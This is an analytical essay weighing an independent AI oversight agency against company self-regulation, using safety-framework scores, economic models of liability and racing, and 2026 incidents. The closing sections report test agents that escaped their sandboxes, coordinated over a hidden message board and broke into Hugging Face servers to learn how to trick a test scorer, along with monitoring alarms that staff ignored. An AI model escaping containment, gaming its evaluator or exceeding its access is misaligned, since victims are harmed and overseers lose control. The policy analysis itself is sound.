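# Costs and benefits of an independent AI safety oversight agency alongside company self-management

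## Company self-management, outside oversight and what counts as a cost or a benefit

An independent AI safety oversight agency is a body outside the AI companies with legal powers to check their safety work and require changes to it. Legislators in the United States and policy researchers in Britain have proposed versions of such a body for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bills often set the threshold for these models at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. For now, the companies that develop and run the models, also called operators, are responsible for day-to-day safety and do most of the work under rules they write themselves. An agency would leave that work to them and add an outside check. Whether the check would be worth its cost depends on how much it would change.

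### How a company manages its own safety

Self-management means that a company sets its own safety rules, tests its systems against them and decides for itself whether to proceed. The rules are usually set out in a safety framework, a published document that names the risks the company tests for and the steps it will take when a model crosses a threshold. The idea dates from 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

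Most frameworks cover abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous, usually helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks and automating AI research. The company then describes the level at which each ability would require new safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help toward creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the next level, "Critical," the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

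Tests show which side of a threshold a model falls on. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test makes a dangerous model look safe. Companies typically test during training, before release and after release. The company then decides on release, watches how people use the model and deals with incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the same process. Staff first confine a new model to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), then test and monitor it while employees use it, and then guard against misuse once the public has access.

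The frameworks differ in how far they bind a company. METR found that nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. All twelve had some provision for accountability, but that category covers oversight by a company's own board as well as by outside reviewers. All twelve also had a revision procedure, which a company can use to move a threshold it comes to find inconvenient.

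Part of company self-management is now a legal duty in California. In *United States*, an overview of the new American rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that since January 2026 the state has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The statute also requires them to follow the framework once they have published it. Companies still choose their own thresholds, however, so the statute holds them to their commitments but doesn't determine how demanding those commitments are.

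### What an outside body could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a company's review of itself can fall short. Developers cannot fully foresee what their systems will do in the outside world, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Developers are also racing to release, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Outsiders are badly placed to notice these problems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than customers, governments and even the company's own directors do.

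The agency's other powers depend on inspection. An inspector with a right to non-public information could read internal test reports, interview staff and examine the model and its training records. Published documents rarely show under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Companies have good reason to keep much of this detail confidential, since it would help thieves or people trying to defeat the safeguards, so publishing more would not solve the problem.

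An auditor is an outside party that examines an organization's records, systems and claims and reports whether the claims are true and whether the organization meets a given standard. Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review. In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. An agency that checked only compliance would find nothing wrong with a company that fully followed a weak framework.

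What an auditor can find out is also limited. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge the third and fourth not yet feasible. An agency that opened next year would therefore have the legal right to inspect companies before anyone had the methods to be sure of its findings.

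An agency's remaining powers go beyond inspection. It could set binding standards, so that companies no longer choose the thresholds. It could also require a company to get a license before operating or releasing a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes one such proposal. An agency could also order a company to stop. After dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, California's governor released recommendations in November 2026 that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Finally, an agency could report to the public on its own authority, whereas a company that invites reviewers in today can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

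A body that has only the first of these abilities, and has it only by permission, is an evaluator that tests and advises, while a regulator can compel companies to act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how the British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor risks but refrained from regulating the development of frontier models. The paper proposes a flexible regulator to fill this gap. Evaluators still do useful work without legal force. The British institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

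The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, show the limits of access by invitation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will get "deep access" to internal models and systems, including source code, training data and conversations with researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. Under those terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to black out confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

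These terms are respectable for a voluntary arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes them but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The published terms don't let Apollo halt a training run or demand documents that OpenAI wants to withhold, whereas a regulator could have both powers.

### Four ways to organize it

Oversight need not come from a government department staffed with government inspectors. The main alternatives differ in who does the checking and who pays for it:

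- A public agency employs its own inspectors and issues binding orders in its own name.
- Licensed private verifiers, or independent verification organizations (IVOs), are private bodies that assess operators' safety measures under a license from the government.
- A supervised self-regulatory organization is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency watches over it.
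- Compulsory insurance is a legal duty on each operator to carry cover for the harm its systems may cause, which gives the insurer a financial reason to inspect the operator and to charge more for greater risk.

Lawmakers can combine these models. California has already passed a law based on the second, and Brundage and colleagues, who favor private auditors, also want an "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. Insurance depends on the other three models, since some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether and would want audit results before setting a price. Every model needs safeguards against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason to please it. Delegation, in which a regulator lets the regulated company's staff or a private body do part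 of the checking, saves public money and brings in scarce expertise, but it also carries a risk of capture.

### What goes on the cost side

The agency's budget is the easiest cost to see but may not be the largest. Companies would also pay reviewers, whose fees tend to rise with the hours worked, and compliance would take up the time of managers, engineers who sit for interviews and lawyers who vet each document. If a fee on the companies funds the agency, as Jayapal proposes, the fee and the budget are the same money and count as one cost.

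Delay is a separate cost. If a company must wait for a review before it releases a model, so must its customers and anyone else the model would help. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system. A one-time approval could therefore soon lose its value, while repeated approvals would add more delays.

Every inspector is also one more person who could leak a secret. The most valuable secrets are a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and the know-how behind them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties in general, so it shows that outsiders can cause security incidents but not how often safety reviewers do. Reviewers may also find vulnerabilities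 that the company had missed, so the net effect on security is uncertain.

Some compliance costs are the same for companies of any size, so an amount that is minor for a large company can keep a small rival out of the market. Drafters can limit this by exempting smaller firms. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework for a federal law would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

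An agency can also make mistakes. It may refuse a model that would have done no harm, a cost that is easy to overlook because nobody can point to the uses that never came about. It may also pass a dangerous model, which can leave people worse off than if there had been no review if they relax their own precautions because of the approval. Both mistakes are a real possibility with present methods. It remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

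### What goes on the benefit side

The chief benefit is harm avoided. An outside reviewer may catch a problem that the company overlooked, or hear about one from an employee who had not told senior management. Staff who expect a review may also do better work beforehand. Homewood and colleagues cite audit research from other fields for the last two effects, but they note that employees may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer.

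Justified trust is also a benefit. A hospital or bank that wants to use a frontier model cannot examine the model itself, and a credible outside report would save each of them from trying. Shared learning is another benefit that no single company can provide, because a body that sees inside several companies can pass good safeguards between them and notice faults they share.

The last benefit is relief from competitive pressure. A company that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals a month to gain ground. Some frameworks build in this pressure. Homewood and colleagues observe that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. If only some companies accept audits, the careful ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the careless ones. A compulsory rule applies to them all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,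 published in November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes shared safety standards but also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Standards strict enough to relieve the pressure might also weaken those benefits.

### Counting only the difference

The marginal benefit of outside oversight is the harm it prevents beyond what self-management already prevents. Suppose that 500 people a year in some town would fall ill if the restaurants took no care at all, but only 100 do because the owners care about their reputation and their customers. The town then hires a health inspector, and the number falls to 80. The inspector's marginal benefit is 20 cases. It would be wrong to credit the inspector with all 420 cases that cleanliness prevents, or to call the inspector useless because the kitchens were already mostly clean.

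Costs follow the same rule. The refrigerators and the soap do not count, because the owners would buy them anyway. The costs of inspection are the inspector's salary, the cooks' time during visits and the revenue lost when the inspector closes a restaurant by mistake. If these come to $100,000 a year, the town pays $5,000 for each illness it avoids, and it can debate whether that is worth it.

The inspector may also change how owners and staff behave. A cook who expects a visit may keep better records of the refrigerator's temperature, but an owner with a certificate on the wall may decide that it is enough and stop checking. The comparison therefore has to be between self-management alone and self-management as it would be with an agency in place. Comparing an agency with no safety work at all would overstate the agency's benefits, and comparing it with a perfect company would understate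 them.

A town can count the people its restaurants make sick, but the AI harms that most worry legislators are rare and very large. Baker Botts notes that the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Analysts therefore can't use yearly totals to measure how much difference oversight makes. They have to infer it from other industries and from experiments, or calculate the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest fall in the yearly probability of a given harm that would cover the cost of oversight.

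The baseline for judging a new agency is also changing. Self-management in late 2026 already includes published frameworks and incident reports under California law, four evaluators inside OpenAI and a voluntary accord with the White House, and Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. None of this would count as a benefit of a new agency, so its marginal benefit is smaller than it would have been in 2023. Yet some of these measures may exist because companies expected regulation. OpenAI linked its agreements with the evaluators to its commitments under the accord, and ITPro attributes the move to political pressure. Companies might cut back their voluntary measures if they came to believe that no agency would ever be created.

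## Economic theory on when outside oversight adds to self-management

Companies would take some care over AI safety even if nobody checked on them, because after a disaster they could lose customers and staff and have to pay large sums in court. Economists ask whether these incentives produce as much care as the public would want and, if not, whether an outside body could make up the shortfall. In their models, self-management has four weaknesses: much of the harm falls on people outside the company, the company cannot pay for the largest harms, its rivals gain when it stops to test, and only the company knows what it has built.

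### Harm to outsiders

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the usual benchmark, in which the right amount of care is the amount that minimizes the total cost to society. This total is the money a company spends on care plus the harm it should expect to cause. If x is the spending, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm an accident would do, the total is x + p(x)h.

Suppose that a company that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x), and that an accident would do $10 billion of harm. The sum of spending and expected harm is smallest when the company spends $99 million, which lowers the probability to 1 in 100. Beyond that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

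A company that expected to bear the whole $10 billion would choose to spend $99 million without any outside pressure. Customers who understand a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, which also gives the company a reason to make it safer. But a cyberattack that an AI model helped carry out may hurt people who never bought anything from the company.

Courts can shift the cost of harm back to the company through liability, the legal duty to compensate victims. Most accident law follows a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. A company that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to do less of a risky activity. Shavell notes that the rule can also fail to influence research and development, because courts find it hard to include in a standard of care. A court may ask whether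 an AI company tested a model properly, but it is less likely to ask whether the company should have trained the model at all.

### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation, which tells companies in advance what they must do. A company that manages its own safety under the threat of lawsuits is close to Shavell's case of liability alone. The comparison depends on four factors: whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. The paper predates frontier AI models, so applying it to AI companies means checking how each factor holds for them.

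**Ability to pay.** A company can lose no more than it owns. If the company in the example has assets of $2.5 billion, a $10 billion accident costs it no more than a $2.5 billion one. It therefore spends $49 million on care instead of $99 million, and an accident becomes twice as likely. Regulation avoids this problem because a company must meet a safety rule whatever its assets. The largest AI companies could pay for most ordinary harms, such as a faulty product or a leak of customer data, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

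**The chance of a lawsuit.** *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a companion paper, notes that victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread thinly over many people. If victims of the $10 billion accident have only a one in four chance of winning compensation, the company cuts its safety spending to $24 million and the probability of an accident rises to 1 in 25. Courts could in principle award four times the harm to make up for the missing cases, but the company has only $2.5 billion, so a $40 billion award would have no more effect than a $10 billion one. Victims of AI misuse face both obstacles. A hospital that criminals attack with a model's help may not know that AI played a part, and it would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model.

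The main argument for leaving decisions to companies is that they know their own risks better than a regulator does. In Shavell's companion model, the regulator knows the average danger that companies pose but not the danger of each one, so it has to set a single standard. Suppose one company could cause $19.6 billion of harm and another $400 million. With the accident probabilities used above, the first should spend $139 million on safety and the second $19 million. A regulator that knows only the $10 billion average would require $99 million of both, which is $40 million too little for the more dangerous company and $80 million too much for the less dangerous one.

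An inspector with access to an AI company's records could narrow this gap in knowledge, which is a reason to give an agency rights of access before giving it detailed rules to enforce. The regulator can also know more than the companies. Shavell extends the model to a danger common to all companies that only the regulator understands. If companies underestimate the danger, regulation corrects their error as well as their incentives. An agency might have this advantage if it had seen the same dangerous behavior in several companies' models.

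Courts incur costs only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator ordinarily checks compliance whether or not it has. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) builds on this difference. Lawsuits are expensive too, and several estimates put their administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. For AI, administrative cost favors liability when harms are frequent, small and easy to see. It matters less for frontier models, because an agency would have only a handful of companies to inspect.

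Shavell concludes that liability should govern ordinary accidents and that direct regulation should constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI presents both kinds of risk, sometimes in the same product. The case for an agency is therefore strongest for harms that are very large or hard to trace, and weak for harms that customers notice and courts already handle.

### When to use both

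An agency alongside self-management would combine the two tools, and Shavell works out when the combination is best. Three results follow from the companion model:

- If companies can pay in full and victims always sue, liability alone leads each company to take the right amount of care. A regulator has nothing to add.
- If those incentives are somewhat weak, a combination is best. The regulator should set a lower standard than it would if it were acting alone, since fear of lawsuits will lead the more dangerous companies to go beyond it.
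- If the incentives are very weak, no company goes beyond the standard. The regulator has to set it as high as if liability did not exist.

The last result bears on a common idea for AI, a light legal minimum that companies exceed voluntarily. In this model, a light minimum works for harms that companies expect to pay for. For the largest harms, companies would do no more than the law required, so a light minimum would leave most of the danger in place. But the model assumes that companies care only about money. An AI company whose leaders also wanted to prevent a catastrophe for other reasons would do more than the model predicts.

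### The race to release

Each company in Shavell's models chooses its level of care without regard to rivals. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) instead models a race between two AI companies to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety precautions moves *s* times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The chance that it avoids the disaster is *a*.

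A simple calculation that ignores the small cost of the precautions and counts winnings per unit of time shows the trap. If both companies are careful, each expects half the prize. If both are reckless, each expects half of a × s. If only one is reckless, it expects all of a × s and the careful company expects nothing. Together, the companies do better by being careful whenever a × s is less than 1. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless expects a quarter of the prize from care and three quarters of a × s from recklessness, so it will choose care only if a × s is less than one third.

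Bova and colleagues call the range between one third and 1 the dilemma zone. Here both companies would gain if both were careful, yet each has reason to cut corners. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from a disaster risk of about 33 percent to one of about 78 percent. At higher risks companies are careful out of self-interest, and at lower risks the model counts the faster progress as worth the danger. (The paper prints the two conditions with the inequality signs reversed, but its prose and worked case fit the version here.)

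To get companies out of the dilemma zone, Bova and colleagues examine a regulatory market, in which private regulators do the checking under government supervision. It works in five steps:

1. The government sets safety targets, licenses private regulators and requires every AI company to use one.
2. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. Good testing costs it one unit of profit and, in the main case, gives it a detection rate of 0.6, meaning that it catches a reckless company 60 percent of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody.
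3. The companies see what the regulator has chosen. They can be careful always, never, or only when the regulator is good enough to catch them.
4. When a regulator catches a reckless company, it slows that company to half the speed of a careful one.
5. The government pays the regulators.

The result depends heavily on how regulators are rewarded. One option is to pay a regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each reckless company it catches. But a regulator good enough to deter recklessness catches no one and loses one unit, while one that doesn't invest breaks even. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, where members of each group tend to copy their more successful peers, regulators stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulators.

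Under the preferred scheme, called vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back from any that let a reckless company through. With companies that take care only when watched, a good regulator gains 0.2 and a lazy one gets nothing. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good testing. Even then, once companies have become careful out of habit, a lazy regulator keeps the full 1.2 and earns more than a good one, so some regulators cut back on testing and recklessness can return.

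With these penalties, welfare is highest at a detection rate of about 0.6. A lower rate leaves too many companies reckless, while a much higher one deters risks that are worth taking in the model. The regulatory market raises welfare inside the dilemma zone but lowers it slightly elsewhere, where it slows companies for little gain. In an illustration by Bova and colleagues based on the language models of 2023, with a disaster risk of around 50 percent and a fourfold speed advantage for companies that skip precautions, most cases fall outside the zone and the market mainly causes over-regulation.

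They also compare the market with a government regulator that has the same detection rate and never stops investing. The government regulator removes all reckless behavior inside the dilemma zone but causes much larger losses outside it. Private regulators do better there because they stop investing in good testing when companies are going to be reckless anyway and it is no longer profitable. This advantage is real only if private regulators stop in the right places and the government can find out independently what they missed. The market would therefore save an agency some inspections, but the agency would still need expertise.

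Much of the case against oversight in this model rests on the basic version's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that caused it, which can make a 30 percent risk look acceptable. If a disaster would instead cost outsiders a hundred times the value of the prize, a risk of just 1 percent would carry an expected loss equal to the whole prize, and haste would have no value to society. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the benefits of early AI, the market improves welfare in a wider range of cases. Once such harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. The detection rate is another reason for doubt, because present methods may catch less than 60 percent of reckless conduct, given the low grade that Brundage and colleagues assign to current audits.

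### Audits backed by penalties

A company can also satisfy its customers on paper without making its product much safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI company that sells to a business customer. The company decides how open to be and how much effort to put into reducing harm, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. If harm occurs and someone has usable evidence, a regulator imposes a penalty.

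A company is only as open as its customers demand, because more openness would cost money and produce evidence against it. A customer that has built its work around the product cannot easily leave, so it gains less from monitoring the company and does less of it. With less evidence available, the company expects fewer penalties and puts less effort into safety. Independent audits counter this by producing evidence that neither the company nor the customer controls.

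The authors work through an example in which the probability of harm is 0.60 if the company makes no effort:

| Setting | Company's reduction in harm | Customer's monitoring | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer locked in, no independent audit | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Customer can switch more easily, no independent audit | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Customer can switch more easily, strong independent audit | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

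In this example, audits could eliminate the harm even if the customer remained locked in. The company's effort equals the penalty multiplied by the company's exposure to detection and divided by the cost of reducing harm. If the penalty is zero, effort is zero however good the auditor is. An agency that could inspect but not punish would add nothing in this model, unless its findings hurt the company in some other way, such as by driving customers away.

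Burnat and Davidson make several simplifying assumptions. They include only one AI company, which makes its decision once, so there is no race and no reputation to protect. Everyone knows from the start how dangerous the product is, so auditors matter only because they supply evidence for penalties. The model leaves out their other job of discovering dangers that nobody knew about.

### Crowding out, capture and delay

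Oversight can reduce the effort others put into safety. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers monitor less when audits make the product safer, which weakens the gain from audits but never reverses it. Their formulas, applied to the example above, imply that the drop in monitoring cancels about a tenth of the gain from a small increase in audits when the customer is locked in, and about three tenths when it can switch more easily.

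When Shavell combines regulation with liability, the standard is a floor, so a company that already does more has no reason to cut back. This holds only if a company that meets the standard can still be liable for harm. If compliance protected it from lawsuits, it would have the same incentive as under a negligence rule, to do exactly what the standard requires, and a weak standard could make a careful company less careful. Lawmakers can avoid this by keeping companies that pass inspection liable for harm.

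Oversight can also support voluntary effort. Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could enforce safety agreements between companies. A company has more reason to keep its agreement if it expects someone to notice when a rival breaks one. These agreements cannot replace government targets, because companies bargaining with one another have no reason to consider harm to outsiders.

Capture is a more serious objection, since it could make oversight worse than having none. The people qualified to inspect AI companies often come from them and may share their blind spots, and a company racing for a large prize can afford to reward a friendly regulator. Bova and colleagues warn that a captured regulator may hide problems that would otherwise have prompted action. They argue that a market with many private regulators is harder to capture than a single agency, but they do not include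 capture in their model. They also expect AI companies to pay more to regulators that give favorable reviews, which would make private regulators easier to capture. For Burnat and Davidson, a captured audit adds little to a company's exposure, so the public pays for oversight and gets almost no benefit. Both papers propose independence as the remedy. For an agency, this would mean secure funding, its own right of access, power to publish unfavorable findings, and penalties it can actually impose.

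The last objection is that oversight slows safe companies most. Shavell's single standard has this effect because it requires the companies that pose the least danger to overspend. A required review can also delay a company that has already tested thoroughly, with little gain in safety. But a careful company can benefit when a regulator slows its reckless rivals. In Bova and colleagues' model, a careful company racing a reckless one expects to win nothing without a regulator. With a detection rate of 0.6 and the half-speed penalty, it expects about 40 percent of the prize, before subtracting the cost of its precautions.

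That reply holds only if the regulator can tell careful companies from reckless ones, since Bova and colleagues assume that it never penalizes a careful company by mistake. The rules must also apply to rivals. If a reckless competitor operates in a country without such rules, oversight slows only domestic companies, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover this case.

### Direction and size

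These models can show the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it holds, but not its size, because nobody has measured the quantities that go into them. Burnat and Davidson describe their example as illustrative and say they did not fit it to data. They find that more audit exposure always improves welfare as long as the company is doing too little, but this finding covers only benefits because it leaves out the cost of running the audits.

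Whether oversight raises or lowers welfare can depend on how much faster a company moves by skipping precautions, a number that reasonable people dispute. In the basic race model, with a disaster risk of 60 percent, oversight raises welfare if skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If it makes the company four times as fast, the dilemma zone begins at a risk of 75 percent, so the same oversight lowers welfare. An AI company may know roughly how much time its safety testing takes, but outsiders can't check the figure without access to the company's records.

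## What the record of AI companies shows about self-management

Outsiders cannot see most of what AI companies do about safety, but they can read the companies' promises and, since the summer of 2026, detailed accounts of several failures. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other organizations' computers during training or testing. Together, the promises and failures give some idea of how much an agency could have added to self-management.

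### What companies promised in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on any criterion it never mentioned, and loose wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

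Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A framework that combined the best commitments made by any of the twelve companies would score 54 percent. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made, although a promise that is easy for a company with weaker models to keep may be harder for a leading one.

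Several criteria concern independent checks on the people who build and release the models:

| Form of oversight | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine others 10% or less |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, ten others 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%, nine others 10% or less |
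| External audit or review | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | None | All twelve 0% |

Even the companies with better scores promised only limited checks. G42, a United Arab Emirates company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, promised yearly outside audits, and Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but both would cover only compliance. No company promised to let evaluators report without interference.

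These scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to share. Stelling and colleagues also set a deliberately high standard and think low scores may be natural in such a young field, so a median of 18 percent doesn't mean that companies take 18 percent of the precautions they should.

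The frameworks' weakest safeguards were those against loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. OpenAI scored highest on these, at 30 percent, and nine companies scored 10 percent or less. These low scores look more significant after the incidents of 2026.

### Promises that companies changed

Some companies have weakened their safety frameworks when revising them. In February 2025, a draft of xAI's framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI may give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change.

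Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had been a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. Version 3 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. It also publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Outsiders can notice when it misses one, but these goals are a weaker commitment than a condition for stopping.

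An agency could have changed this outcome, because a pause rule that binds every company removes the main reason for dropping it. A law that only enforces companies' own promises may instead lead them to promise less. California, for example, can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

### Three sets of break-ins

The 2026 incidents differ in how long the company took to notice a break-in and then to tell the victim. The dates below come mainly from the companies and, for Australia's Medicare portal, from the government documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

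| Break-in | Began | Company knew | Company told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20, after 9 days | By July 21, within a day |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | April, for the earliest | July 24, after about three months | July 27, after 3 days |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12, after almost eight weeks | September 10, after about four weeks |

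### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

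Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. The company linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later and said so publicly on July 21.

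OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team repaired a service that the agents had overloaded and let testing resume without understanding what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI's framework had scored 90 percent for having a board committee that can overrule management, but such a committee can do little about a warning that goes no further than the staff on call.

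OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signs should have led it to act sooner. It already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

An inspector who visited a few times a year would probably not have caught any of this, since the attack lasted only a few days. A binding standard would have had a better chance. If an agency had required companies to monitor every test of hacking ability, the alert might have come in time, but staff would still have had to act on it, which they failed to do on June 27. If an agency had required companies to report every escape from a test environment, outsiders would have learned of OpenAI's May observation about six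 weeks before the break-in, provided the team had recognized that it needed reporting. An agency could hardly have sped up the public disclosure, because OpenAI made it a day after learning the truth.

### The review that OpenAI invited

OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and took no payment. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

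OpenAI (2026) had first described the attack as an attempt to obtain the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. A company that accepted the first explanation might have responded by hiding the answers better, leaving the main cause in place.

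Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that under their agreement with OpenAI they could not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents got, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, so the missed warnings of May and June were out of scope. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published.

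An agency could have started by asking why staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior.

Existing law gives outsiders some power to demand evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. A state prosecutor can compel a company to hand over records but is unlikely to have METR's technical knowledge. An agency could have both that legal power and the technical knowledge.

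### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic began looking for similar failures on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its tests of hacking ability that day and by the next day had found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic notified those organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an error in a contractor's test environment that gave the models access to the internet.

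The earliest incident dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Anthropic has also admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Outside confirmation came more slowly than for OpenAI. At the start of September, Anthropic was still only planning an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

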